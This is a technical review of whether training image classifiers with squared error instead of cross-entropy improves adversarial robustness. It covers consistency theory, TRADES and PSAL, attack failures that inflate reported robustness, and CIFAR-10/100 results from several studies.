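| 0.9 everywhere | 50% | 1.204 | 0.820 | 0.500 |
| 0.501 everywhere | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| From 0.499 to 0.501 | 100% | 0.695 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Always answering "cat" is the best strategy here, with an error of 50%. The bottom network is always wrong, yet under both cross-entropy and squared error it ranks well above the confident network in the top row and almost level with the middle one. Under the $\rho$-margin loss, the confident network ranks first, well ahead of the others. This loss doesn't satisfy the inequality, because $\Phi(\rho) + \Phi(-\rho)$ is 1 while $2\Phi(0)$ is 2.

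Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that, for most sets of models in common use, no bound that holds for all data can guarantee an adversarial error less than 50 points above the best possible, however small the excess loss. This matches the gap in the table. The theorem applies to non-increasing convex losses and to losses for which $\Phi(s) + \Phi(-s)$ is constant. Cross-entropy is covered because it is convex. Squared error on probabilities isn't, because with two classes it equals $2p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the wrong class, and a bounded function of the score can't be convex unless it is constant.

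The inequality above still holds for squared error on probabilities, because the two classes' probabilities sum to one and the sum of their squares is therefore at least 1/2, with equality at a score of zero. It also holds for squared error on logits, which is convex but not non-increasing. Replacing cross-entropy with either kind of squared error therefore doesn't make adversarial training consistent.

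The result is a limited concern because the failure requires an image whose two possible classes are equally likely. Zhong obtains useful bounds for two of the failing losses under Massart's noise condition, which requires every input's true class probability to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. Most CIFAR-10 images show a clear object, so they probably satisfy a similar condition. Inconsistency also matters only when the worst-case loss stays well above zero, because a loss close to zero guarantees an adversarial error close to zero. The loss does stay high for current networks on test images, since they still misclassify a large share of those images under attack.

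Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent for every distribution of data, even for linear models. Their positive results therefore need extra conditions, chiefly that some model in the set has zero adversarial error. They argue that this is realistic for neural networks because a network trained on the training and test sets together can reach 100% adversarial accuracy. That result shows that a network can fit those particular images, but not that it can have zero adversarial error on all images of the same kind.

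### TRADES and a replacement for it

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that TRADES is inconsistent. They construct two problems, one where a linear model can reach zero adversarial error and one where it can't. In both, the minimiser of the TRADES loss differs from the classifier with the lowest error for every value of $\beta$. The proofs use two classes, $\ell_2$ perturbations (limited by the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images), and linear models whose weight vector has length 1.

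The fixed length matters because such a model can't lower its loss on the solvable problem by scaling up its output. It can only rotate its boundary, and minimising the TRADES loss gives the wrong angle. A network free to scale its logits could bring both parts of the TRADES loss close to zero on that problem, and its error would then be close to zero too. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that minimising the TRADES loss gives deep networks the wrong boundary in practice.

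Their replacement, PSAL, has two terms. The first sums a decreasing function of $z_t - z_j$ over the wrong classes $j$ on the clean image, so each wrong class contributes separately. The second penalises the distance that the vector of these differences moves under attack, and the attack maximises this distance. The theory uses the distance itself, while the experiments use its square.

The guarantee for PSAL is weaker than the contrast with TRADES suggests. When some model has zero adversarial error and the related margin loss can also reach zero, the guarantee reduces to an upper bound on adversarial error by the PSAL loss. Cross-entropy under attack, divided by $\log 2$, is also an upper bound on adversarial error.

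PSAL did beat TRADES in every setting that Awasthi and colleagues tried, with three training runs for each method. The size of the gain depended on the attack used to measure it:

| Dataset and network | Gain under 40-step PGD on the margin | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.50 |
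| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 2.72 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 2.11 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the numbers in each network's name give its depth and width multiplier. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The gains in robust accuracy shrink by more than half under AutoAttack, although PGD on the margin is itself a sensible attack. One possible reason is that the best checkpoint was chosen during training using the same PGD attack, which favours networks that resist that attack in particular. On SVHN, the remaining gain of 0.24 points is close to the variation between runs.

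### The lowest loss that an attacker must allow

Consistency compares a network with the best one of its type. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, by García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), bounds how low the worst-case loss can go for classifiers of any type. Earlier work had done this for the loss $1 - p_t$, a version of the error count for classifiers that output probabilities. The 2025 paper extends the result to convex losses in general, including cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities.

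The main idea is to assign each training image one number, the largest loss an attacker can force on it, and to minimise the average of these numbers. The numbers can't be chosen freely, because if the attacker can move a cat image and a dog image to the same point, the classifier has to give a single prediction there, which can't fit both labels. For a finite set of images, minimising the average is a convex optimisation problem that involves no network or gradient attack.

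The solution also gives the best robust classifier. At any point $x'$, let $a_i$ be the smallest of these worst-case losses among the images of class $i$ that the attacker could have moved there. For cross-entropy, the best prediction is a softmax of the $-a_i$. For squared error it is

$$p_i = \max\big(\tfrac12 (c - a_i),\, 0\big)$$

with the level $c$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose images from three classes can reach the same point, with $a_i$ of 0.28, 0.78 and 2. Then $c$ is 1.53 and the prediction is (0.625, 0.375, 0).

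Under squared error, the ideal classifier can give the third class zero probability, even though the input could belong to that class, because the loss on any image is at most 2. Under cross-entropy, giving zero probability to any class that could be present would make the worst-case loss infinite. The difference between bounded and unbounded losses, which makes squared error's gradient fade on bad mistakes, therefore affects even the ideal classifier, not only training by gradient descent.

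García Trillos and García Trillos computed lower bounds for 60 points in a plane and for 200 MNIST digits, using a family of losses that runs from $1 - p_t$ to cross-entropy, but not for squared error. When the attacker is strong enough to make three equally common classes indistinguishable, their bound for cross-entropy approaches $\log 3 = 1.099$. The corresponding value for squared error is 2/3, which comes from predicting 1/3 for each class. Their theory gives no estimate of how far actual CIFAR-10 networks are from the best possible squared error.

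### When the training loss weakens the test

A network that Robey and colleagues trained against an attack with a single gradient step is an extreme example of how a test can mislead. Its final checkpoint was 75.43% accurate on clean images and 94.22% accurate under the same one-step attack, but 0.00% accurate under AutoAttack's version of PGD. Training had made the one-step attack ineffective without making the network robust.

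Changing the training loss can have a similar effect, because standard attacks rely on assumptions about the outputs that hold under cross-entropy training. Some of the largest claims for squared error come from an early study with this problem, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018). Saito and Roy trained three networks of the same DenseNet design without adversarial training. The first used cross-entropy and the second used squared error on probabilities. The third replaced the one-hot labels with codewords, which were random vectors of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. It produced 128 outputs in the same range and predicted the class whose codeword was nearest to them.

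They used seven attacks, with most settings at the defaults of the CleverHans software library. Four take steps along the sign of the loss gradient: the one-step fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method that repeats it, a variant with momentum, and PGD. For these four, they changed the loss to squared error when the network had been trained with it. The L-BFGS attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen class. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest one. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that makes one logit exceed the others.

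The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies. The limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Squared error on probabilities | Codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| One gradient step, limit 0.1 | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, limit 0.1 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Basic iterative, 10 steps of 0.05, limit 0.1 | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |
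| DeepFool, 40 iterations | 3.1% | 6.1% | 58.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2% | 3.9% | 58.6% |

The other rows make it hard to believe that squared error is as strong a defence as it looks under PGD alone. Ten large steps did far more damage than PGD's 40 small ones within the same limit, and on the codeword network even a single step did more damage than 40. A longer search should find at least as many errors as a short one, so PGD was failing to climb the loss.

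DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which work from the class scores, reduced the accuracy of the network trained with squared error on probabilities almost to that of the cross-entropy network. Neither attack has a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so these rows don't measure robust accuracy at 0.1. The codeword network's 58% is also suspicious, because an attacker with no limit can always succeed by replacing a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. Any remaining accuracy therefore reflects the attack's failure to search well. Perturbations made for the cross-entropy network and transferred to the codeword network left it with about 61% under both attacks, so direct access to the codeword network had helped the attacker very little.

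The Carlini–Wagner attack is weak against the codeword network because it assumes that the largest output marks the predicted class, but the network's 128 outputs don't correspond to classes. Saito and Roy recognised this and wrote a version that compares distances to the codewords. With that version, the share of images that the attack could make the network assign to a chosen class rose from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST and from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline figures, an accuracy gain of up to 98.7 points and a fall in targeted success of up to 99.8 points, both come from the original attack on the MNIST codeword network, so they provide very little evidence about robustness.

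The adapted attack succeeded every time against the cross-entropy network but not against the codeword network, and Saito and Roy took this remaining difference as evidence that the codeword network was more robust. But the adapted attack has no size limit either, so a success rate below 100% more likely means that its search was still poor. Saito and Roy also report that convolutional layers trained with squared error had up to three times less capacity to amplify a change in their input, but lower capacity, like small logits, doesn't by itself make a network harder to fool.

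### Attacks on distances to fixed vectors

Squared distance to a fixed vector is a poor loss for an attacker to maximise, even when the attacker knows the vectors. If the output is $z$ and the target class's vector is $c_t$, the gradient of $\|z - c_t\|^2$ with respect to the output is $2(z - c_t)$. Training brings $z$ close to $c_t$, so on a well-fitted image this gradient is nearly zero and its direction depends on the small remaining error. If the output slightly overshoots the vector, the attack's first step pushes it further out, which makes the correct answer more secure. Squared error on logits has the same problem. When the target logit is 1.02 and should be 1, raising the loss means raising the target logit. Squared error on probabilities avoids this overshoot because the target class's probability $p_t$ can't exceed 1.

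A margin avoids it as well. The network picks the nearest vector, so the attacker should make some other vector $c_j$ nearer than $c_t$. The difference in squared distance is

$$\|z - c_t\|^2 - \|z - c_j\|^2 = 2z^\top(c_j - c_t) + \|c_t\|^2 - \|c_j\|^2$$

An attacker can treat $-\|z - c_j\|^2$ as the logit of class $j$ and run any standard margin attack. The margin of class $j$ over the target class $t$ is then $\|z - c_t\|^2 - \|z - c_j\|^2$, which is positive exactly when class $j$ has a higher logit than the target class. Its gradient with respect to the output $z$ is constant, so it does not shrink or reverse during the attack.

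The best-known defence of this type is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Before training, it fixes one centre per class, with all centres the same length and as far apart as possible. Training then minimises half the squared distance between an image's features and its class's centre. This is meant to pack each class's features tightly together, which the paper argues should help the network learn robustly. The paper reported clear gains over cross-entropy.

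Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined the centre-loss defence and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They circumvented all thirteen, although the original papers had generally tried to adapt their attacks to the defences. Against the centre-loss defence, an attack whose objective better matched how the network picks a class removed most of the reported robustness. The defence's own training loss was the wrong thing for the attacker to maximise, although it had looked like a fair test because the network minimises it.

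### A margin theorem and its test

In theory, squared error can also help without adversarial training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that under certain conditions a network trained with squared error keeps its decision boundary at least some fixed positive distance from the data, so an attacker limited to less than that distance can't cause an error.

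The theorem assumes that the classes are separable, meaning that no region of inputs contains more than one class. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and it behaves like a much simpler model with fixed features. Practical image networks learn their features, so they don't fit this description well. The distance from the boundary to the nearest image could also be positive but well below 2/255, which is too small to be useful. A bound for squared error doesn't show that cross-entropy does worse.

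Hu and colleagues also tested ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-16-10. At a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, the accuracies were:

| Training loss | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 37.47% | 5.37% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.04% | 0.33% |

Squared error's lead over cross-entropy is 36 points under PGD and 5 under AutoAttack. About six in seven of the images that survived PGD fell to AutoAttack, so most of the apparent robustness was a failure of the attack. Some advantage remains, but a network that fails on nearly 95% of images at such a small limit isn't robust in any practical sense. A better-adapted attack might lower even the 5.37%. (Hu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, which is a separate comparison.)

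They designed an angle attack to suit their form of squared error. Their labels are vectors of equal length pointing to the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. Because their lengths are equal, the label nearest the output is the one at the smallest angle to it, so only the output's direction affects the predicted class. Squared distance also depends on the output's length. With three classes and labels of length 1, an output of length 3 pointing exactly at the target label has a squared distance of 4 and is classified correctly. An output of length 1 at 61 degrees to the target, leaning towards another class, has a squared distance of 1.03 and is misclassified. An attacker maximising squared distance would choose the first output, much as in Robey and colleagues' example. The angle attack maximises the angle to the target instead, so the attacker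 gains nothing by lengthening the output.

The angle between the output and the target vector is a better guide than squared distance to whether a prediction is correct, but it doesn't fully determine this when there are many classes. With ten classes, the prediction is certainly correct below about 48 degrees and certainly wrong above about 84. In between, it depends on whether the output leans towards one wrong class or is spread across several. A margin attack avoids this ambiguity by comparing the target class with each wrong class separately.

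## Measured effect on robust accuracy

In the best-controlled comparison, replacing cross-entropy with squared error on probabilities raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss, using only the original training images, and tested the networks using AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives means and standard deviations.

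| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
| Standard | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| Standard | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16 | 49.63 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy and KL | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14 | 49.57 ± 0.28 |

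In standard adversarial training, the gap of 1.02 points is too large to attribute to random variation between training runs, since its standard error is about 0.14 points. That standard error doesn't include the sampling error from the choice of 10,000 test images, which is half a point for a single accuracy near 49%. The sampling error on the gap should be smaller, because both networks are tested on the same images and probably fail on many of the same ones.

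Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for cross-entropy and 0.05 for squared error. They chose these rates based on a preliminary experiment, which seems fairer than using the same rate for both. Squared error replaces cross-entropy throughout the training objective, changing both the attack and the weight update, so the result can't show which change helped.

With TRADES, robust accuracy rose by only 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.17, so the gain could easily be chance. Clean accuracy rose more clearly, by two points. But $\beta = 6$ can have a different effect under each loss. If the network gives the target class 0.9 on the clean image and 0.7 on the perturbed one, and a single wrong class gets the rest, we can compare the penalty's gradient on the perturbed image's target logit with the clean term's gradient on the clean image's target logit. Before multiplying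 by $\beta$, the penalty's gradient is 2 times as large under cross-entropy and KL, and 4.7 times as large under squared error. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.5 under both. A fair test would vary $\beta$ for each loss and compare the resulting curves of clean against robust accuracy, but the ResNet-18 experiment uses only one value.

### Loss clipping

The clipped rows use a loss threshold of 0.4 for standard training and 0.3 for TRADES. Pang and colleagues say only that they clip the loss values at every training step. Their theory suggests that the threshold is a floor, because it predicts that SCORE gets worse once the ordinary robust error falls too low. If so, the program replaces a loss $\ell$ with $\max(\ell, 0.4)$ in standard training, and an image whose loss is below 0.4 contributes no gradient.

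If the floor applies to each image separately, an image drops out of training once its squared error falls to 0.4. With ten classes, this happens when $p_t$ is between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. The network already classifies these images correctly, since any squared error below 1/2 guarantees that. Clipping would therefore keep training focused on perturbed images that the network gets wrong or only just gets right.

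The measured benefit is mostly in clean accuracy, which rose by 0.67 points in standard training. Robust accuracy rose by 0.22 points in standard training and 0.13 points with TRADES, but both gains could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues report no clipped cross-entropy run, so the full 1.24-point gain from cross-entropy to clipped squared error combines the effects of changing the loss and adding clipping.

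### Testing the non-target term

Squared error's gain has two possible sources, its term for the spread over wrong classes and its gradient, which fades on badly misclassified examples. The preliminary experiment by Pang and colleagues helps to separate them. They trained a ResNet-18 with each of eight losses at three starting learning rates and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Loss | Depends on spread over wrong classes? | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
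|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (KL) | No | 53.02 | 51.52 | 47.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | No | 51.75 | 51.85 | 49.10 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | No | 40.08 | 41.86 | 46.49 |
| $\ell_1$ distance | No | 43.87 | 46.77 | 47.76 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | No | 43.71 | 45.02 | 46.36 |
| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | No | 50.96 | 52.00 | 47.51 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | Yes | 52.16 | 52.74 | 51.13 |
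| Squared error | Yes | 54.63 | 54.01 | 51.13 |

The most useful comparison is between squared error and the squared $\ell_1$ distance. When a single wrong class holds all the non-target probability, the squared $\ell_1$ distance is exactly twice the squared error, so their gradients on the logits point in the same direction and shrink on the same mistakes. Apart from this difference in scale, the two losses differ only when several wrong classes share the probability. Squared error gave higher robust accuracy at every learning rate, by 3.7, 2.0 and 3.6 points. With each loss at its best learning rate, the gap is 2.6 points.

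The unsquared $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ distances form a second such pair. With a single wrong class, the $\ell_1$ distance is $\sqrt2$ times the $\ell_2$ distance, and again only $\ell_2$ changes with the spread across wrong classes. Robust accuracy was higher with $\ell_2$ at all three learning rates, by 8.3, 6.0 and 3.4 points.

The fading gradient doesn't seem to help on its own. Cross-entropy lacks it but scored a point higher than the squared $\ell_1$ distance, which has it, when each ran at its best rate. The non-target term is therefore the likelier source of squared error's advantage. That term isn't enough by itself either, because the $\ell_2$ distance includes it and still scored slightly lower than cross-entropy.

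This is the most direct evidence that wrong-class information matters in adversarial training, and it has three weaknesses.

The first is scale. For the same prediction, the squared $\ell_1$ distance is between 2 and 3.6 times the squared error. A larger loss acts much like a higher learning rate, and trying three rates only partly corrects for that. The table provides a check on how much this can matter, because with one-hot labels the $\ell_1$ distance is exactly twice the $\ell_\infty$ distance. At a rate of 0.05, $\ell_1$ therefore takes the same gradient step as $\ell_\infty$ at 0.1. The attacks are also the same, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The two runs differ only in random variation and in weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate. Yet these nearly identical experiments gave 46.77% and 43.71%, a gap of three points.

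That gap is larger than the 2.6 points between squared error and the squared $\ell_1$ distance. It may overstate the problem, because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ networks trained badly, reaching only 65% and 58% clean accuracy, and a poorly fitted network may be more sensitive to weight decay. The squared-error and squared $\ell_1$ networks both reached about 80%. Even so, the comparison between those two should be repeated with the losses rescaled to match.

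The second weakness is the attack. Pang and colleagues call this a qualitative study and didn't run AutoAttack on it. At the rates chosen for the main experiment, robust accuracy fell by about 4.6 points for both cross-entropy and squared error when the test changed from PGD to AutoAttack, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The squared $\ell_1$ network's accuracy might have fallen by more or less than that.

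The third is that the table gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The direction of the result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the two pairs agree at all three rates, but its size is much less certain.

### Larger networks and generated images

Pang and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets on a mixture of original images and a million generated by a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to turn random noise into pictures. They used TRADES with squared error and compared the results with an earlier recipe by Rebuffi and colleagues, which uses KL divergence. The changes went well beyond the loss:

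| | KL baseline | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 1,024 | 512 |
| Epochs | 800 | 400 |
| Penalty weight $\beta$ in the published training commands | 5 | 4 |
| Label smoothing in the published training commands | 0.1 | None |

(Label smoothing moves a little of the one-hot label's probability to the other classes.)

The baseline is also uncertain, because *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports higher scores for the same earlier recipe. The next table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The perturbation limit is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, except in the last row, where it is 128/255 in $\ell_2$.

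| Dataset and network | Baseline in Pang and colleagues | Baseline in Wang and colleagues | Squared error, $\beta = 3$ | Squared error, $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 89.01 / 63.35 | 88.57 / 63.74 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 63.66 / 31.08 | 62.08 / 31.40 |
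| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 65.56 / 33.05 | 63.99 / 33.65 |
| CIFAR-10 in $\ell_2$, WRN-28-10 | 90.24 / 77.37 | 91.79 / 78.69 | 91.52 / 77.89 | 90.83 / 78.10 |

Squared error with $\beta = 4$ beats the lower baselines in every row on both measures, but its robust accuracy is below that of the higher baselines in four rows out of five. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, probably explains the discrepancy. The lower baselines and the squared-error runs both omit it because Pang and colleagues found that its effect might depend on implementation details. Omitting CutMix from both sides is reasonable, but it means that squared error beat a weakened version of the earlier recipe.

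The gain in clean accuracy comes largely from $\beta$. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues report squared error at five values:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64 | 60.78 |
| 5 | 87.19 | 61.05 |
| 4 | 87.89 | 61.11 |
| 3 | 88.60 | 60.89 |
| 2 | 89.28 | 60.13 |

At $\beta = 6$, squared error beat the lower baseline by 0.67 points on clean images and 0.05 under attack. Cutting $\beta$ to 3 added two more points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect with KL divergence. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 3 with KL and better generated images, clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.20.

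The averages over repeated runs are lower than the figures in the comparison with earlier work. At $\beta = 4$, the average robust accuracy is 61.11% with a standard deviation of 0.27, while the comparison uses 61.51%. The average lead over the baseline is therefore 0.38 percentage points instead of 0.78.

The shorter training, by contrast, puts squared error at a disadvantage. In a KL experiment with a million generated images, Wang and colleagues increased the batch size from 512 to 1,024 images and the training length from 400 to 800 epochs, the same differences as between the two recipes here. Robust accuracy rose from 63.35% to 63.96%. If squared error gained the same 0.6 points from longer training, its average lead for the smaller CIFAR-10 network would be about one point, similar to its lead with ResNet-18. The same rough correction on CIFAR-100 gives anything from a lead of 1.2 points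 to a deficit of 0.4, depending on the network and the baseline. The published comparison doesn't include the KL run needed to settle the question, one with the same images, batch size, epochs and range of $\beta$ as squared error.

Pang and colleagues checked whether squared error had merely made the networks harder to attack using gradients. They ran 40-step PGD with five restarts at increasing perturbation limits, up to one that allows any image, and accuracy fell to zero on both datasets. A network whose gradients were useless to the attacker would probably have kept some accuracy. The check rules out a severe failure of the attack, but it wouldn't detect an error of about one percentage point at 8/255, which is the size of the effect in question.

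### Simplex labels and a different attack

Hu and colleagues report a larger gain, about three points. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three or seven attack steps per update and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Attack steps in training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 86.87 | 37.08 |
| 3 | Squared error | 87.31 | 40.46 |
| 7 | Cross-entropy | 84.50 | 41.88 |
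| 7 | Squared error | 84.52 | 44.76 |

The squared-error networks used simplex labels without a softmax and were trained against the angle attack, so the gain can only be attributed to the loss, label vectors and attack together.

A stronger training attack probably doesn't explain the higher robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that the angle attack rarely beat ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, even against networks trained with squared error. If the angle attack is also weaker during training, using it there would normally lower robust accuracy.

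The low baseline is a bigger concern. With seven steps, cross-entropy reached 41.88%, 6.5 points below what Pang and colleagues got from the same type of network with ten steps. The squared-error network, at 44.76%, is also well below that cross-entropy result. Three extra attack steps are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The choice of checkpoint may explain it, since Liu measured 47.88% for a cross-entropy ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint and 41.07% at its last. If Hu and colleagues tested final checkpoints, their three-point gain may come largely from reduced robust overfitting and could shrink under early stopping. They don't report how much the results for these networks varied between runs.

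### The learning-rate schedule can reverse the result

Liu tested squared error after the softmax and rescaled squared error on logits, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint. Random erasing blanks out a patch of each training image. IDBH is a stronger augmentation that combines erasing with shifted crops and changes to colour and shape.

| Schedule and augmentation | Cross-entropy | Squared error after softmax | Rescaled squared error on logits |
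|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped, flips and crops | 47.88 | 48.43 | 45.49 |
| Stepped, with random erasing | 47.55 | 49.75 | 46.04 |
| One-cycle, with IDBH | 50.66 | Not reported | 51.54 |

Squared error after the softmax gave higher robust accuracy in both comparisons, by 0.55 and 2.20 points. These are single runs. If they vary as much as those of Pang and colleagues, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. It is unclear why erasing would help squared error so much and cross-entropy not at all.

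The results also suggest that the program squared the distance, although the printed formula doesn't. In the eight-loss experiment, clean accuracy was about five points lower with the unsquared $\ell_2$ distance than with cross-entropy, with each loss at its most robust setting. Liu found the opposite under the one-cycle schedule, where the softmax version ended training with higher clean accuracy, 84.21% against 82.52%.

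Under the standard stepped schedule, robust accuracy was 2.4 points lower with the rescaled loss than with cross-entropy, so a researcher who had tried only that schedule would have concluded that the rescaled loss doesn't work. The comparison is unfair, however, because the rescaled loss needed a starting learning rate 100 times lower. Under the one-cycle schedule, where the learning rate rises and then falls, the rescaled loss beat cross-entropy by 0.9 points. Changing both the schedule and the augmentation raised robust accuracy by six points with the rescaled loss and by less than three with cross-entropy.

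The IDBH row is the best test of squared error on logits, because both networks share an augmentation and a schedule. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 84.84% for squared error and 84.64% for cross-entropy. Squared error led in robust accuracy by 2.31 points under ten-step PGD but by only 0.88 under AutoAttack. More than half of its lead under PGD arose because PGD was a weaker attack on the squared-error network. In another experiment, Liu trained networks at perturbation limits from 1/255 to 20/255 and found squared error consistently more robust at 8/255, but PGD may have exaggerated that advantage too, since it was the only attack used.

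The best ResNet-18 score, 52.30%, was achieved with weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the weights from successive training steps. Liu reports no cross-entropy result that combines IDBH with weight averaging, so the 0.76 points that averaging added shouldn't be attributed to the loss. On a Wide ResNet without extra images or averaging, the rescaled loss reached 54.55% and cross-entropy with IDBH reached 54.10%, with clean accuracy again almost the same.

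Liu also independently repeated the TRADES comparison. At the last epoch, the KL version reached 49.54% and the squared-error version 50.14%, a gain of 0.60 points, which is in line with the 0.30 that Pang and colleagues measured. The gap is larger, 1.07 points, at the checkpoints with the best PGD accuracy, but only because the KL checkpoint chosen this way had lower AutoAttack accuracy than the final one. It is unclear whether the two versions used the same schedule, since the paper's summary of methods lists a stepped schedule for TRADES and a cyclic one for the squared-error version, while its results list both under the same new protocol.

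### A baseline that doesn't match its source

With a million generated images, Liu claims that rescaled squared error beats the KL method of Wang and colleagues. The two use the same network, a WRN-28-10, with the same batch size and number of epochs. But the scores quoted for the KL method differ from the ones in the original paper:

| Method | Source of the figures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
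|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled squared error | Liu | 92.30 | 61.95 |
| KL, $\beta = 5$ | Liu | 91.99 | 61.46 |
| KL, $\beta = 5$ | Wang and colleagues | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| KL, $\beta = 2$ | Wang and colleagues | 92.46 | 62.32 |

The shortfall of 1.9 points is too large to be ordinary variation, because the original figure for robust accuracy is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.12. Liu may have retrained the method, in which case some detail of the set-up must have changed. Compared with the published figure, rescaled squared error is 1.4 points less robust, rather than half a point more robust.

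The network trained with rescaled squared error has higher clean accuracy than the KL network with $\beta = 5$, but the KL network with $\beta = 2$, in the last row, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the squared-error network. This counts against reading the squared-error and $\beta = 5$ results as different points on the same trade-off. The published results give no reason to prefer rescaled squared error when a million good generated images are available, although a difference in the images or the code could be hiding an advantage.

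Liu also reports 65.62% for a larger network trained with five million generated images and describes this as good enough for the top of RobustBench. Wang and colleagues had already reached 67.92% with five million images and a WRN-70-16, though they trained it for twice as long.

### Larger datasets

None of these groups compared the losses in adversarial training on ImageNet. The closest experiment, by Liu, used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, and trained the networks against a one-step attack, which takes little compute. Rescaled squared error reached 18.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best of four other methods reached 17.64%. Those methods also differ from it in other parts of the training recipe, so the gap of about one percentage point can't be attributed to the loss.

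Results with ten classes may not carry over to a thousand. With a thousand classes, the initial gradient of squared error on probabilities is only 1/500 the size of cross-entropy's, so the learning rate would need a much larger adjustment than the halving that worked for CIFAR-10. Squared error on logits needed larger constants on ImageNet even without an attacker, and the constants chosen for CIFAR-10 under attack may not suit ImageNet.

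### The RobustBench record

In early 2023, the strongest results on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from networks trained with cross-entropy and KL divergence. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, using TRADES with $\beta = 5$ and label smoothing. Pang, one of the two lead authors, had led the work on squared error a year earlier.

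That choice isn't evidence that squared error is worse. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a better diffusion model helps, so they kept an existing recipe and changed the images, and they didn't compare losses. Their experiments do show how a gain of one point compares with what other changes bring. All of these use KL-based TRADES on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Robust accuracy before | After |
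|---|---|---|
| Add a million generated images | 54.37 | 63.35 |
| Use 50 million generated images instead of one million | 63.35 | 64.53 |
| Use a WRN-70-16 instead of a WRN-28-10 | 63.35 | 65.54 |
| Train for 800 epochs instead of 400, with 20 million images | 63.69 | 65.66 |
| Let the diffusion model know which class it is drawing | 62.45 | 63.35 |
| Add label smoothing of 0.1 | 62.83 | 63.35 |

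For a ResNet-18, the first million generated images raised robust accuracy nine times as much as switching from cross-entropy to squared error did. The gain from squared error is closer to the gain from telling the diffusion model the class, and squared error adds no computation. It is not known whether the gain from squared error would add to the others, because no matched comparison of the two losses has used images of this quality.

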